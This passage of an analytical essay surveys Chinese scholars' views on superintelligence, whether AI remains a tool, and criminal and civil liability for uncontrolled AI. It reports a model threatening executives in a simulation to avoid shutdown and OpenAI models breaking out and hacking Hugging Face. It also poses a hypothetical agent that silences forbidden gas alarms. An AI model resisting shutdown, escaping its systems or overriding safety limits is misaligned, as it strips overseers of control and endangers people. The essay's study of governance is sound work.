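Even if Gao is right about who started the race, it is no safer. A country that believes it must catch up has a reason to shorten its tests, whether its rival acts out of greed or fear. If anything, Gao's account strengthens the objection, because it makes rapid development a duty for the socialist side. The long coexistence of the two systems that Wang Shuixing describes would keep up this pressure for decades.

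Liu Weibing and Li Wenbo's remedy for alienated technology includes the "new nationwide system" (新型举国体制), under which the Chinese state concentrates money and talent on strategic technologies. The state uses that system mainly to catch up faster in those technologies.

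## Scholars who doubt superintelligence, and the dispute over whether AI stays a tool

Some Chinese scholars doubt that anybody could reach superintelligence, in which case a race towards it would not matter. Their reasons differ, and evidence against one often doesn't affect the others. Liu Yongmou, a philosopher at Renmin University in Beijing, thinks companies are selling a fantasy. A second criticism is that the fear of AI comes from Christian ideas about the end of the world. The computer scientist Chen Xiaoping and the philosopher Xu Yingjin argue that AI works only within limits people set for it.

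Thinking that AI is overhyped is a separate position from all of these. Fu (2025), in *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism*, collects complaints from Chinese officials, executives and academics, mostly about wasted investment, lost jobs and exaggerated claims for large language models. Zhu Songchun, for example, says the field is "exciting on the surface, but chaotic when it comes to substance". But Zhu also directs a state-backed programme to build general AI, so he evidently doubts the popular approach more than the goal itself.

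### Liu Yongmou: a name without an agreed thing

Liu called superintelligence research a "dangerous fantasy" in April 2025, at a forum Yang Qingfeng moderated. According to Fudan University's *Exploring the Ethical Frontier of Machines and Humanity’s Future* (2025), he dismissed general AI as a marketing ploy by technology firms that face few restrictions. He said that machines that resemble people too closely spread anxiety and terror. He also warned that relying on general AI, itself an unresolved variable, to solve existing problems is like "extinguishing fire with gunpowder".

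These complaints are in tension, because superintelligence can't cause a disaster if it is only a marketing ploy. Liu may mean that pursuing it is dangerous even if nobody succeeds. Companies would meanwhile release systems they only half understand, and governments might neglect more ordinary remedies.

A year earlier, Liu Yongmou (2024) had published a more careful version, *通用人工智能的复杂面孔* ("The complex faces of artificial general intelligence"), which separates three ways of talking about general AI. Engineers have no agreed definition or measure of it, which leaves them in a "nominalist dilemma" (唯名论困境), where they have a name but no agreement on what it refers to. Promoters oversell it, which helps the industry grow but also causes problems. Humanities scholars use predictions about the future to criticise technical and social risks. Liu asks policymakers to weigh all three and find a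 path that suits China.

Liu's premises are that nobody agrees on what general AI is and that the people who promise it often profit from doing so. These are good reasons for governments to be wary of basing policy on such promises, but they don't show that very powerful AI won't arrive. Planets existed long before astronomers adopted a formal definition of them in 2006. To refute Liu on his own terms, someone would need an agreed test, a system that passes it, and judges with no financial interest in the result.

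Liu thinks superintelligence is a fantasy, but he still wants "limited growth" in AI, with developers concentrating on controllable applications that serve people. That is arguably a tighter limit than Zeng Yi's, even though Zeng fears superintelligence.

Yang replied at the forum that people should view superintelligence as "a tangible reality". This was too strong, and he conceded in an article that November that he had not set out to prove superintelligence possible. In January 2026 he responded to critics of the whole topic by arguing that superintelligence points toward "supra-empirical questions", meaning questions beyond experience. This partly concedes Liu's point, because if what matters about superintelligence lies beyond experience, it is hard to say what observation could show that Yang was wrong.

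The same forum launched the *Minority Report*, which lists Liu as a co-publisher even though he attacked its main thesis on the day it came out. Chinese academic reports often carry the names of people who disagree with them, so a list of contributors is weak evidence of what each person believes. In *ASI*, Yang, Liu and Yan (2025) divide earlier writers into realists and anti-realists about superintelligence, and acknowledge that people who think it feasible are still in the minority.

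### The end of the world as a Western story

The best-developed version of the religious criticism is American. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci attributes two popular beliefs to the Jewish and Christian apocalyptic tradition: that computers will soon become transcendently intelligent, and that people will upload their minds into them. The Hong Kong philosopher Yuk Hui uses the theological word for the doctrine of last things in the title of his essay *ChatGPT, or the Eschatology of Machines* (2023). The essay begins with the fear and enthusiasm that followed ChatGPT's release, including newspaper articles that announced the end of education.

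Liu Fangxi's comparison of the singularity with religion is the closest parallel on the mainland, but Liu blames capitalism, an explanation that would apply equally in Shanghai and San Francisco. The claim that talk of AI risk serves American interests also differs, because a government can use fears that people sincerely hold.

The religious criticism needs three premises. Stories about AI must resemble stories about the apocalypse, Western writers must have inherited that pattern, and they must believe in the danger because of the pattern rather than the evidence. The first two are plausible, at least for mind uploading, which looks like a technical version of eternal life. The third is much harder to establish, and it would be doubtful if people without the religious background looked at the evidence and became equally afraid.

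Some Chinese scholars warn about AI on grounds that don't depend on the biblical apocalypse. Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist who won the Turing Award, has spoken of the "existential risks" (生存性风险) of language models. Fu reports that his example was a model that, in a simulation, sent threatening emails to executives to avoid being shut down. Liu Yidong, a historian of science at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, wants to stop the development of general AI and blames profit and herd behaviour for the rush to build it.

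A defender of the theory could reply that Chinese scholars got the fear from Western books and news. There is some evidence for this. In September 2026 *Global Times*, a Party-owned newspaper, retold an American report about worried researchers at the AI company Anthropic. As Cowhig shows, the headline called it a "doomsday warning" (末日警告), and 末日, "last day", is also the word in the Chinese name for the Last Judgment. Religious language can therefore reach people who don't share the religion, which makes the theory difficult to test.

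At the Fudan forum, Pan Tianqun of Nanjing University described an "Ω-agent", a superintelligence that might leave Earth and merge with the cosmos. Pan drew on Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit priest who spent about twenty years in China and saw cosmic history as a rise toward ever more powerful forms of intelligence. Moynihan's *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates* describes Teilhard having an epiphany about evolution, intelligence and extinction while watching the moon rise over the trenches of the First World War.

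Even if the theory about the fear's origins is right, the fear could still be justified. Georges Lemaître, a Catholic priest, proposed what became the Big Bang theory. Some physicists disliked how much it sounded like Genesis, but he was right that the universe was expanding.

### Chen Xiaoping: AI in a closed world

Chen Xiaoping heads the robotics laboratory at the University of Science and Technology of China, in Hefei, and chairs an AI ethics committee at the country's main AI association. He doubts superintelligence on technical grounds, arguing in *Artificial Intelligence* (Chen 2021) that existing AI requires "closed" application scenarios and that its impressive abilities do not come entirely from learning by itself.

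Chen Xiaoping (2024) explains what this means for language models in *大模型的逻辑增强与人工智能驱动的行业创新*, a paper on adding logic to large models. Roughly, people close a domain by describing it in a formal language that leaves no uncertainty, so that a system can determine whether any conditions *c* in that language imply any goal *g*. Everyday language leaves uncertainty, but people can sometimes close an open domain.

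Chen's favourite example is the self-taught Go program AlphaGo Zero. In classical planning, the value *Q* of making move *a* in position *s* is

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′)

where *R* is the immediate reward, *V* is the value of each position *s′* that might follow, *T* is the probability of reaching it, and γ gives later rewards less weight. In Go, *T* depends on the opponent's reply, which the program can't know. AlphaGo Zero instead used

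Q(s, a) = Σ V(s′) / N(s, a)

which is the average estimated chance of winning over the *N* times it had tried the move in its search. In Chen's view, this removed the opponent from the calculation and closed the game.

Self-play doesn't completely remove the opponent, though, because the program learns mostly about opponents who play like itself. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues later trained an adversary that regularly beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program built on similar principles, by playing in ways that would lose to a decent amateur. So a system can fail badly even in Chen's model case. This makes his worry about reliability more persuasive, but it weakens his case that closing a domain removes the problem.

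Chen argues that language models can't become logically reliable just by training on more data, because natural language is open and no dataset can cover it. They predict which word tends to follow which others, and he considers this different in kind from logical inference. He supports the claim with tests from 2023 and 2024:

- A model had to count 27 negation signs in front of a letter. It counted 28, which turns a denial into an assertion.
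- GPT-4 had to find numbers in a list of eleven that add up to 37. All eleven were even, so no selection could work, but Chen reports that GPT-4 went on answering such questions with solutions that broke one of the conditions.
- The mathematician Timothy Gowers asked how many crossings a farmer needs to take two chickens over a river in a boat that holds one person and two animals. The model said at least five. The answer is one.

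Chen considers a program reliable at a task only if it always gets the task right. He sets this strict standard with factories in mind, some of which need accuracy of 99.9 percent or more. He proposes letting a language model translate a user's request into the formal language of a closed domain. An engineer would then check the translation, and a separate program would do the reasoning by following explicit rules.

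Chen claims that training can't supply logic and that nobody can guarantee AI's behaviour in an open world. If better training produced models that reasoned well, that would refute the first claim but not the second, because a guarantee has to cover cases nobody has tried. The second claim also offers little comfort to anyone worried about loss of control. A system can be both unreliable and powerful outside closed domains, and most people who fear AI fear that combination.

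### Xu Yingjin: the ceiling of human wisdom

In *阐释的偏差* ("Deviations of interpretation"), the Fudan philosopher Xu Yingjin (2022) blames films for teaching the public to expect humanoid robots, all-knowing computers and machines that converse as easily as people do. In *I, Robot*, a central computer decides to sacrifice some people for the good of humanity. Xu interprets its reasoning as a calculation that there aren't enough resources for everyone. He objects that the calculation leaves out the fact that people produce things as well as consume them, and that the computer has no neutral standpoint from which to ration survival among nations and families.

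More generally, he argues that computing power isn't knowledge. A computer can calculate a missile's path only because people have already worked out aerodynamics. People have no agreed framework for moral questions that they could give it. Since an AI system's wisdom comes from people, in his view it can't exceed present human wisdom and answer everything flawlessly.

Xu also thinks people worry too much about autonomous weapons, because commanders would still choose the area and the possible targets. He finds it hard to imagine any organisation wanting to develop an automatic weapon completely outside human control. He is probably right, but his argument doesn't rule out an accident in which a system that people intended to control goes beyond its limits.

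The article came out in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT. Xu thought existing technology could hardly produce a program that talked as freely as the one in the film *Her*, a view that soon became outdated.

### What counts as a tool

Scholars who doubt superintelligence and those who worry about it disagree most directly about whether AI can stop being a tool. The dispute is harder to follow in English because "agent" can mean either a software agent or a subject, a being that knows and acts in its own right. Chinese authors have separate words for these, 智能体 (*zhinengti*, "intelligent body") for a software agent and 主体 (*zhuti*) for a subject.

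Wang Xingfu (2025), a Fudan philosopher, describes the first kind in *AI时代的技术突破与风险反思*, an article on technical breakthroughs and risk. People give an agent a task and a goal, and it plans the steps, calls on other software and finishes the job by itself. Such a system could still be a tool in Xu's sense, because people chose its goal. Marxists such as Liu Fangxi and Wen Ping consider it a tool because people made it and its intelligence comes from humans.

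The other side uses a more demanding idea of agency. Yang treats AI as a knower in the rupture argument. Liu Yidong (2024) writes in *应急伦理治理* ("Emergency ethical governance") that general AI is "not a new tool but a new species", so he thinks it is a mistake to describe it as another industrial revolution. Sun Kaiqi and Wang Jue (2026), of Southeast University in Nanjing, criticise the tool view in *逆向价值对齐困境下人工智能治理范式重构* ("Reconstructing the AI governance paradigm under the dilemma of reverse value alignment"). They warn of "reverse value alignment", in which AI deceives people about values, people then hand decisions over to it, and its values finally colonise theirs. They want to treat humans and AI as two subjects in balance. But something can change people's values without being a subject, as television did.

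Wei Yidong (2025), of Shanxi University, looks for a middle position in *人工智能发展如何抉择* ("How should AI development choose?"). Wei distinguishes machines without minds, machines with minds, and "quasi-minded" (拟心) machines in between, which interact and complete cognitive tasks. The middle category describes modern chatbots quite well, but an engineer can't use it to predict whether a chatbot will obey.

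Li Guojie, a computer scientist, may hold the most useful position, because he separates consciousness from danger. In *Where are the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence?*, Li (2026) rejects talk of machine consciousness and even of "machine values". He wants AI that extends the will of human society and has no independent mind. He fears "unconscious intelligence" that civilisation doesn't constrain, that keeps changing the real world, and that has no kill switch. By contrast, Zhao Tingyang thinks people can control any machine that isn't self-aware.

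Xie (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence will not Replace Humans but Could Destroy Them*, likewise treats AI as a small part of human automation technology but does not find this reassuring, since a tool can destroy its user.

### What AI systems have done

By late 2026 AI systems were doing much that the doubters had thought out of reach. One example is *Hello, AI* (2026), a fourteen-chapter introductory textbook from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.1 produced its text and diagrams on 2 September, the day of the model's public release, and the course's professor reviewed the book.

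The doubters' arguments have held up worst in mathematics, where results began to undercut them before Chen's 2024 article came out. In 2023 Google DeepMind's FunSearch, which uses a language model to write and improve short programs, found a larger solution to one case of the cap set problem than any previously known. The problem is to find the largest number of points that can be placed in a high-dimensional grid with no three in a line. In July 2024 DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest. AlphaProof combines a language model with the kind of self-training used in AlphaGo Zero, and it writes its proofs for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. AI has advanced a long way in mathematics since then.

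These results are hard to reconcile with Chen's claim that training can't give language models logical ability. A system that regularly confused a statement with its denial would be unlikely to produce such proofs. The division of labour is also the reverse of Chen's design, in which the language model passes on the question and a program with explicit rules does the reasoning. Here AI found the proof and a program with explicit rules checked it.

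But Chen could fairly point out that formal mathematics is about as closed as a domain can be, and that people had to translate the Olympiad problems into Lean's language before AlphaProof could start. AlphaProof's success doesn't refute his doubt about guarantees. *Caging AI*, a 2024 essay, raises a narrower doubt, arguing that general AI cannot innovate about matters independent of human knowledge without outside experiments. AlphaProof doesn't test this claim, because a proof starts from axioms that people already have.

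The limit Xu places on AI has exceptions, because AI systems have now answered some questions that no person could answer before. His moral point still stands, since no theorem can settle how to weigh one person's life against another's.

Liu's charge of marketing is also weaker, since a proof checker's results don't depend on commercial interests. However, proving theorems isn't the same as exceeding people in nearly every field, and there is still no agreed definition, a gap Liu pointed out in 2024.

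Incidents are more direct evidence than proofs of whether AI stays a tool. In Andrew Yao's example, a model threatened executives, but only in a simulation. A *New York Times* article that Cowhig excerpts describes a real case from July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of the company's systems and hacked Hugging Face, an online library of AI models.

Whether these systems were still tools depends on the definition:

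| What makes AI a tool | What would end this | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People made it out of human knowledge | Nothing that people build could | No incident could count against it |
| People choose its goals | It pursues an aim that nobody gave it | Unclear; models exceeded their limits, but this alone doesn't show an aim of their own |
| People can keep it within limits and stop it | It evades restrictions or a shutdown | OpenAI's models broke out of its systems; a model in a simulation tried to avoid a shutdown |
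| It has no experience or purposes of its own | It becomes conscious | Nothing that settles the question |

No AI behaviour could refute the Marxist definition, so it can't be used to judge whether a system is safe. Xu's definition mostly holds, but his argument about motives fails because a model can exceed its limits without any company wanting it to. Federico Cugurullo, a Dublin geographer whose work a Chinese university journal published in translation in 2026, calls uncontrollable AI a myth because a few powerful groups control its development and spread. Those groups do have that control, but OpenAI also controlled the development of its models, and they still broke out.

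Li's view fits the evidence best. We can explain how OpenAI's models could break out and hack another company without assuming they are conscious. But the danger he describes also requires that nobody can switch the system off, and a breakout alone doesn't show that.

Wang and Ma rely on functionalism, the theory that a mental state depends on what it does rather than what it is made of, so they think a machine could in principle be conscious. Li denies that AI is artificial consciousness. Better performance at mathematics won't settle their disagreement about consciousness, because they also disagree about what would count as evidence.

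### Who has changed position

None of the main doubters appears to have publicly changed his mind since 2024. Liu is an outside adviser to the 2026 Fudan report on superintelligence, but that isn't evidence that he has changed his mind, and neither was his co-publishing of the *Minority Report*. Chen's 2024 article keeps his earlier criterion and applies it to language models. The clearest shift is on the other side, where Yang used to criticise the continuity thesis and now uses it as a premise.

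Less prominent scholars may have changed their minds without writing about it. According to Fu, the latest available survey is one by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, in which most experts had negative attitudes toward the development of large language models. It dates from March 2023, before the release of China's first AI chatbot, and Fu notes that some of the experts may have changed their views since then.

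## Legal scholars: liability, personhood and rules for uncontrolled AI

If an AI system causes a death, a judge has to decide whether anybody committed a crime and who must compensate the family, even if philosophers still disagree about whether AI is a tool. Chinese legal scholars have therefore mostly treated loss of control as a question of whom the law should blame when a machine does something nobody told it to do. They have written less about how to prevent such behavior.

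### Robots as offenders

The fiercest dispute began among criminal law scholars in the late 2010s. After the State Council, China's cabinet, published a national AI plan in July 2017, articles on AI and criminal law multiplied. Many were about whether a "strong" AI, meaning one with awareness and a will of its own, could itself commit a crime.

Liu Xianquan (2019), of East China University of Political Science and Law, argues that AI could bear criminal responsibility. He divides the history of robots into three stages: past robots, such as cash machines, followed fixed programs; today's "weak" AI learns but has no will; and future strong AI would decide and act for itself. His article later appeared in Japanese as *人工知能時代における刑事責任の変遷* ("Changes in criminal responsibility in the age of AI").

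The Chinese word for robot, 机器人, literally means "machine person", and Liu Xianquan takes this almost literally, treating robots as part machine and part person. He puts a cash machine at 10 to 30 percent person, weak AI at perhaps 50 to 70 percent, and strong AI at over 90 percent, but doesn't explain how these percentages would be measured.

The percentages illustrate his main principle, that responsibility follows control. Criminal law punishes people because they can recognise what they are doing and can stop themselves. He argues that as machines gain these abilities, the people behind them have less control over what happens, so the law should shift responsibility accordingly.

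He changes little for weak AI, which he treats as a tool that its developers and users are responsible for. If one person builds a robot for committing crimes and another knowingly uses it, both are guilty of an intentional crime. A developer who carelessly leaves a flaw in the program may be guilty of negligence. If the harm comes from the limits of the technology and nobody could have foreseen it, he considers it an accident for which nobody is guilty.

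In his view, strong AI would meet the law's conditions for an offender because it could perceive the facts through electronic eyes and ears, judge them by the norms in its program, and choose whether to act. It would also resemble a human more than an organisation does, and China's 1997 Criminal Law already treats organisations as offenders. He also cites as precedents a 2016 proposal in the European Parliament for "electronic personality" and Saudi Arabia's grant of citizenship to a robot called Sophia.

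Liu Xianquan's opponents object that nobody can imprison or fine a program. He replies that lawmakers first decide what is a crime and then find a suitable penalty, as they did when they began fining organisations. For an AI without a body, he proposes deleting its data (which he compares to cutting off a murderer's hands), modifying its program, or deleting the program as a kind of death penalty. A robot with a body could lose its freedom while people re-educate it.

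He also defends writing about such machines before they exist. He argues that lawyers who prepare for strong AI will have worried for nothing if it never comes, but if it comes and they haven't prepared, people may no longer be able to regulate it and may end up under its control. He gives more weight to Stephen Hawking's warnings than to the reassurances of Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, because businesspeople have a commercial interest in avoiding regulation.

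Liu Xianquan's argument for preparing early doesn't support the penalties he proposes for AI. Each penalty requires access to the machine's program or body, so a court could punish only an AI that people still control. Convicting an AI that had escaped in the way Hawking feared would achieve nothing. The argument supports safeguards rather than adding AI to the list of possible offenders. Liu does want some safeguards for weak AI, such as development standards and strict checks on developers' qualifications.

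### "False problems"

Later in 2019, Liu Yanhong of Southeast University in Nanjing attacked AI law research as a whole in *人工智能法学研究的反智化批判* ("A critique of anti-intellectualism in AI law research"). She complains that legal scholars attach "AI" to any topic, invent problems, and offer policy advice when they should be working out legal doctrine. She doesn't name Liu Xianquan but rejects nearly every step of his argument.

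Liu Yanhong begins with the difference between automation and autonomy. In 2015 a robot killed a worker at a Volkswagen plant in Germany, and Chinese scholars often cite the case as the first killing by a robot. She says the machine ran an automatic routine and couldn't think, so this was an ordinary industrial accident. By these scholars' logic, she writes, lawyers should have been studying AI ever since tractors began injuring farmers. She also mocks articles that treat cash machines as AI, since China has had them since 1987. This criticism doesn't quite fit Liu Xianquan, who places cash machines in the age before AI.

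She describes Saudi Arabia's grant of citizenship to the robot Sophia as a publicity stunt by a country that didn't let women drive at the time. Liu Xianquan admits that Sophia is far from having a will of its own, so the case has little value as a precedent.

Her best argument is against punishing AI. Repair shops delete data and replace programs every day without needing a conviction. A penalty is supposed to hurt and to express condemnation, but an AI feels less than an ant does. If the aim is to make the machine safe, technical rules for its developers and users would be enough. She also rejects the comparison with organisations, because an organisation's will always comes from people, such as the managers who vote for a decision.

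She then asks why a strong AI, cleverer than people and free to act, would accept a legal framework that today's professors designed for it. By then, she suggests, AI would be thinking about how to legislate for humans. This is a serious objection to criminal liability for strong AI, but a poor reason for lawyers to ignore the subject. If the law can't restrain such a machine once it exists, the only useful rules are those that apply to people before it is built.

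In *人工智能是适格的刑事责任主体吗？* ("Is AI a qualified subject of criminal responsibility?"), Ye Liangfang (2019), of Zhejiang University, points out that those who think robots can be offenders have future strong AI in mind, while their opponents often reply with facts about weak AI. The Volkswagen example has this weakness. Ye wants a "thorough" denial that AI can be criminally responsible, so he argues that strong AI is impossible. He says that machines only copy existing knowledge and cannot learn anything new, that nobody can give them consciousness, and that they have no feelings.

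The claim about new knowledge has become harder to defend since AI began to produce new mathematics, but Ye's point about feelings doesn't depend on it. Punishment deters people because they expect it to outweigh what they gain from a crime, and Ye thinks a machine can experience neither the benefit nor the pain. He compares robot trials to the animal trials of medieval and early modern Europe, and observes that convicting a rat doesn't discourage other rats. In one such trial, in 1522, a church court in Autun, France, tried a group of rats for eating the barley crop, and their lawyer got them off.

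An AI might still respond to a threat without feeling anything, but perhaps not in the way a court intended. In Andrew Yao's example of the model that threatened executives, the prospect of a shutdown led it to resist.

### After ChatGPT

The dispute continued after chatbots became common. *生成式人工智能的发展与刑事责任能力的生成* ("The development of generative AI and the emergence of criminal capacity") classes ChatGPT as weak AI but argues that lacking a human body, life or a brain doesn't by itself rule out criminal responsibility. It then suggests that generative AI, like people, may be subject to moral laws as well as natural ones. From this it presumes that AI could have free will, but that possibility is a poor basis for a criminal conviction.

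Ren Yanjun and Nie Ran (2024) take the opposite view in *强人工智能刑事责任主体资格的否定* ("Denying that strong AI can bear criminal responsibility"). They doubt that strong AI will arrive, and argue that even if it did, its ability to recognise and control its actions would have no meaning in criminal law. Finally, they argue that criminal law exists for human beings. This comes close to assuming the conclusion, but it may also be the most honest statement of what many opponents of AI criminal responsibility believe.

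A newer position separates the one who carries out a criminal act from the one who bears responsibility for it. Wu Yisen (2025), of Renmin University, proposes this in *人工智能犯罪归责的行为主体论路径* ("An acting-subject approach to attributing responsibility for AI crimes"), arguing that scholars who would punish AI can't say when their theory should start to apply, and that those who call it a tool can't deal adequately with its autonomy. Criminal law already separates acting from responsibility for small children, since a six-year-old can set fire to a barn but can't be guilty of arson. Similarly, an AI could count as an "acting subject" (行为主体), and a court would then ask how people took part in what it did.

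However, Wu requires that the AI have "autonomous awareness" (自主意识) when it acts and that its action be socially equivalent to a human one. The first condition raises the same difficulty that Wu sees in the theory of robot offenders, because a court would need a way to tell whether the machine had that awareness.

### The disabled alarm

Suppose a chemical plant uses an AI agent to keep production running. The plant manager has forbidden it to change the gas alarms. False readings keep setting off the alarms and stopping the line, so the agent changes a sensor setting to silence them. A week later, gas leaks and a worker dies.

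If a person had done this, the case would be fairly simple. Since 2021, Chinese law has made it a crime to switch off a safety alarm at work when doing so creates a real danger of a serious accident, even if nobody is hurt.

Liu Xianquan would first ask what kind of AI the agent is. If it is weak AI, the court looks for carelessness by the developer or the manager. If it is strong AI and acted on its own will outside its program, the agent is the offender and the court might order its deletion. But "outside its program" is hard to apply to a system that learned its behaviour from data. Nobody wrote rules for most of the agent's proper behaviour, so the lack of a rule telling it to silence alarms doesn't show that it acted outside its program. The agent also broke the manager's order while pursuing the manager's goal, which isn't good evidence that it had a will of its own.

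Liu Yanhong would treat the death as an industrial accident, much like the one at Volkswagen. The court would decide who broke a duty of care, and the company would fix or remove the agent without calling this a punishment. Ye would divide those duties among the designer, manufacturer, seller, buyer and user. All three scholars would therefore look for a human defendant in a case involving today's AI, but they disagree about machines that didn't exist when they were writing.

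Wu's approach treats the agent as the one that silenced the alarm and the people around it as possible participants. A court could then apply rules made for groups of human offenders, but some of those rules would help the company. If one member of a gang goes far beyond the plan, the others usually aren't responsible for the excess. People may also rely, within limits, on others to behave properly. A manager could therefore argue that the agent exceeded the plan and that it was reasonable to expect it to obey. But Wu's approach also covers supervisory negligence, which would count against the manager, who had a duty to check.

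Liu Xianquan's principle has a similar effect. If human responsibility shrinks as the machine's control grows, a developer could reduce its liability by building a less controllable machine. The law should probably require more care instead from anyone who releases a system they can't fully direct.

The case is hardest when nobody was careless. Liu Xianquan would then call the death an accident, and more deaths could be classed this way as agents become less predictable. A court might avoid that result by asking whether the developer should have foreseen the kind of thing that happened, rather than the exact sequence of events. After OpenAI's models broke out of the company's systems in July 2026, a developer could hardly claim that nobody had imagined an agent getting round a restriction.

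In *刑事合规视野下人工智能的刑法评价进路* ("Assessing AI in criminal law from the perspective of compliance"), Yu Chong of China University of Political Science and Law proposes a more practical way to use criminal law. Yu complains that colleagues are writing "science-fiction criminal law" (科幻刑法学) and argues that the law should judge developers' conduct rather than the machine's behavior. Companies would have to make their algorithms explainable and their data transparent before anything goes wrong. In the chemical plant example, the court could then ask whether the developer had tested how the agent behaves when an alarm interferes with its goal.

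### Who pays

Civil liability is easier to assign than criminal liability, because a court can order compensation without deciding that anyone deserves punishment. Shi Guanbin (2019), of Hainan University, argues in *人工智能民事主体资格论* ("On civil personality for AI") that the law could make AI a legal person with its own liabilities. Compulsory insurance would cover an AI's debts, as capital covers a company's. Shi doesn't think the change is urgent, since existing law can still cope, and thinks the decision should depend on whether the change would benefit people.

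Liu Yanhong had already objected that insurance money belongs to people, so the AI itself wouldn't be paying. Shi could reply that a company's capital also comes from people. But then the compensation comes from the insurance, and a legislature can require insurance without making anything a legal person, as it does for cars.

Sun Jin and Paziliya Yusufu (2026), of Wuhan and Xinjiang universities, propose "limited legal personality" for AI in *全球人工智能治理的立法观察* ("Observations on AI governance legislation around the world"), a report for the World Internet Conference. The AI would bear certain procedural responsibilities, while people would keep the final responsibility. They don't explain what an AI would do with a procedural responsibility. They divide duties for software more clearly: the developer makes the basic model safe, the deployer tests it for the setting, and the user operates it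 according to the rules. They also look favourably on the compulsory insurance that they find in European rules for high-risk systems.

This division works best when one system has one chain of people behind it. Suppose the chemical plant uses a maintenance agent and a production agent from different developers. The maintenance agent reports that the gas sensors are faulty and asks the production agent to ignore them, which it does. Each developer can argue that its own agent behaved reasonably given the information it had. The plant's operator chose to connect the agents but may not have known how they would interact, and neither developer could test them together.

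Wu's rules for joint offenders at least recognize that several actors can cause one harm together. But they still require a human who is at fault, and in this case nobody may have known enough to be at fault. A sensible rule would require the company that connected the agents to test them together, and let the victim's family claim from that company first. The company could then pursue the developers, who are better placed than the family to argue about which agent misled which.

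Compensation can help after one death, but no insurance fund could repair an irreversible loss of control, and there might be nobody left with the authority to order payment. Liability can deter developers from taking such risks only if they expect to be around to pay.

### Draft laws and agile governance

Scholars have also proposed rules that apply before anyone is harmed. A team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model AI law in August 2023 and revised it the following spring. The model law would require a permit to develop or provide the kinds of AI on a "negative list". In March 2024 a different group of legal scholars proposed a law with stricter duties for "critical AI" (关键人工智能). None of these texts has legal force.

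A permit system can deal with loss of control without settling whether a machine is a person, because officials can ask what a system can do before they allow it. Its effectiveness depends on which systems are listed as needing a permit. A list organized by industry could include a medical program that reads X-rays but miss a general-purpose agent that can work in any industry.

China has so far preferred separate rules for recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) identifies "agile governance" (敏捷治理) as the dominant academic justification for this approach. Its leading advocate is Xue Lan, a Tsinghua scholar who chairs the national expert committee on AI governance. Xue and two co-authors argue that bureaucratic regulators can't easily keep up with fast technical change. They propose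 sorting AI risks into types and choosing regulatory tools to suit each type.

In practice, this usually means starting with guidelines and standards, watching how they work, and later making some of them binding. Sun Jin and Paziliya Yusufu recommend regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tries out a product under supervision. Officials decide who may enter, monitor the trial data, and then let the product onto the market or send it back for more work.

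The approach lets officials correct their mistakes. Lawmakers writing a detailed AI statute in 2021 could not have taken ChatGPT into account. But the approach also leaves companies unsure what the law will require next. Zhang and colleagues cite an article in *Science*, with co-authors from DeepSeek and Alibaba, that praises China's openness to innovation but calls for a single AI law to make the rules clearer and more consistent.

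Learning from experience has a deeper weakness as a way to regulate severe risks, because regulators have to survive the harm to learn from it. If a recommendation algorithm treats users unfairly, officials can change the rules next year. They can't do that after an irreversible loss of control, and they may not get a smaller accident first as a warning. Sun Jin and Paziliya Yusufu recognise part of this when they say that holding people responsible afterwards isn't enough for systems that escape their intended goals. They want minimum transparency standards, compulsory human supervision, and circuit breakers that stop critical systems.

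Xue's own wish to stop AI from improving itself without human engineers implies a similar exception, because such a ban must be in place before anyone sees the harm. Agile governance can coexist with fixed limits if officials decide in advance which mistakes are tolerable enough to learn from.

### Planning for an emergency

Zhang and colleagues make one of the more detailed proposals for setting such limits in China. The team, from universities in China, Britain and the United States, wrote in English for an international conference on computing and society. They compare Chinese laws, standards and voluntary commitments with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and with laws in California and New York. They then look at where the Chinese system could include frontier safety policies, in which a developer says in advance what it will do if a model becomes dangerous.

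Such a policy consists mostly of if-then commitments. For example, if tests show that a model could seriously help someone build a biological weapon, the developer might restrict access to it or not release it. People can agree on the response even if they disagree about when a model will reach that point.

Zhang and colleagues fit AI safety measures into China's Emergency Response Law, which divides disaster management into prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. Policies that set thresholds and safeguards would belong to prevention, and regular tests for dangerous abilities would belong to monitoring. They recommend that regulators require both. Using this law is politically shrewd because officials would be extending a system they already use for floods and epidemics instead of copying an American company's idea.

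They define an AI catastrophe as loss of life, injury or damage on the scale of a major natural disaster, meaning at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. This threshold is far below extinction. The definition would cover a bad industrial accident, but not the single death at the chemical plant.

Their evidence that the authorities already take such catastrophes seriously is mixed. A national emergency plan of February 2025 listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. But it also listed network data security, and most data breaches aren't catastrophes. Official safety guidance refers more directly to loss of control and weapons of mass destruction. However, Zhang and colleagues point out that catastrophic risk entered Chinese policy through non-binding documents such as this guidance, while the binding rules mainly concern content and ordinary security.

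Voluntary promises haven't filled the gap. Zhang and colleagues cite a Concordia AI survey which found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations. The other ten may have run tests without publishing them. DeepSeek, for example, has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability without releasing the results, but outsiders can't check unpublished results. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the Chinese companies MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI promised to publish safety frameworks, but none had done so by the time of the study.

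Foreign companies have also broken or weakened their promises. Eight of the twenty companies that signed in Seoul hadn't published a framework. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, saying that one company can't solve the problem alone. Zhang and colleagues reasonably conclude that governments should make such policies compulsory. A legal duty would only partly address Anthropic's concern, because the developer's rivals abroad could still continue.

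### Data and content first

Most legal scholars rank severe risk well below the problems that already reach courts and regulators. Sun Jin and Paziliya Yusufu open their report with data security, algorithmic bias and liability. They give a few paragraphs to systems that escape human purposes and to the worry that people who rely on AI will stop thinking for themselves. Yu Chong considers data security and the regulation of algorithms the core issues. Liu Yanhong would narrow the agenda further by dropping copyright in AI-generated work, which she considers another false problem. She argues that a machine can't write a poem because it knows nothing of love or loneliness.

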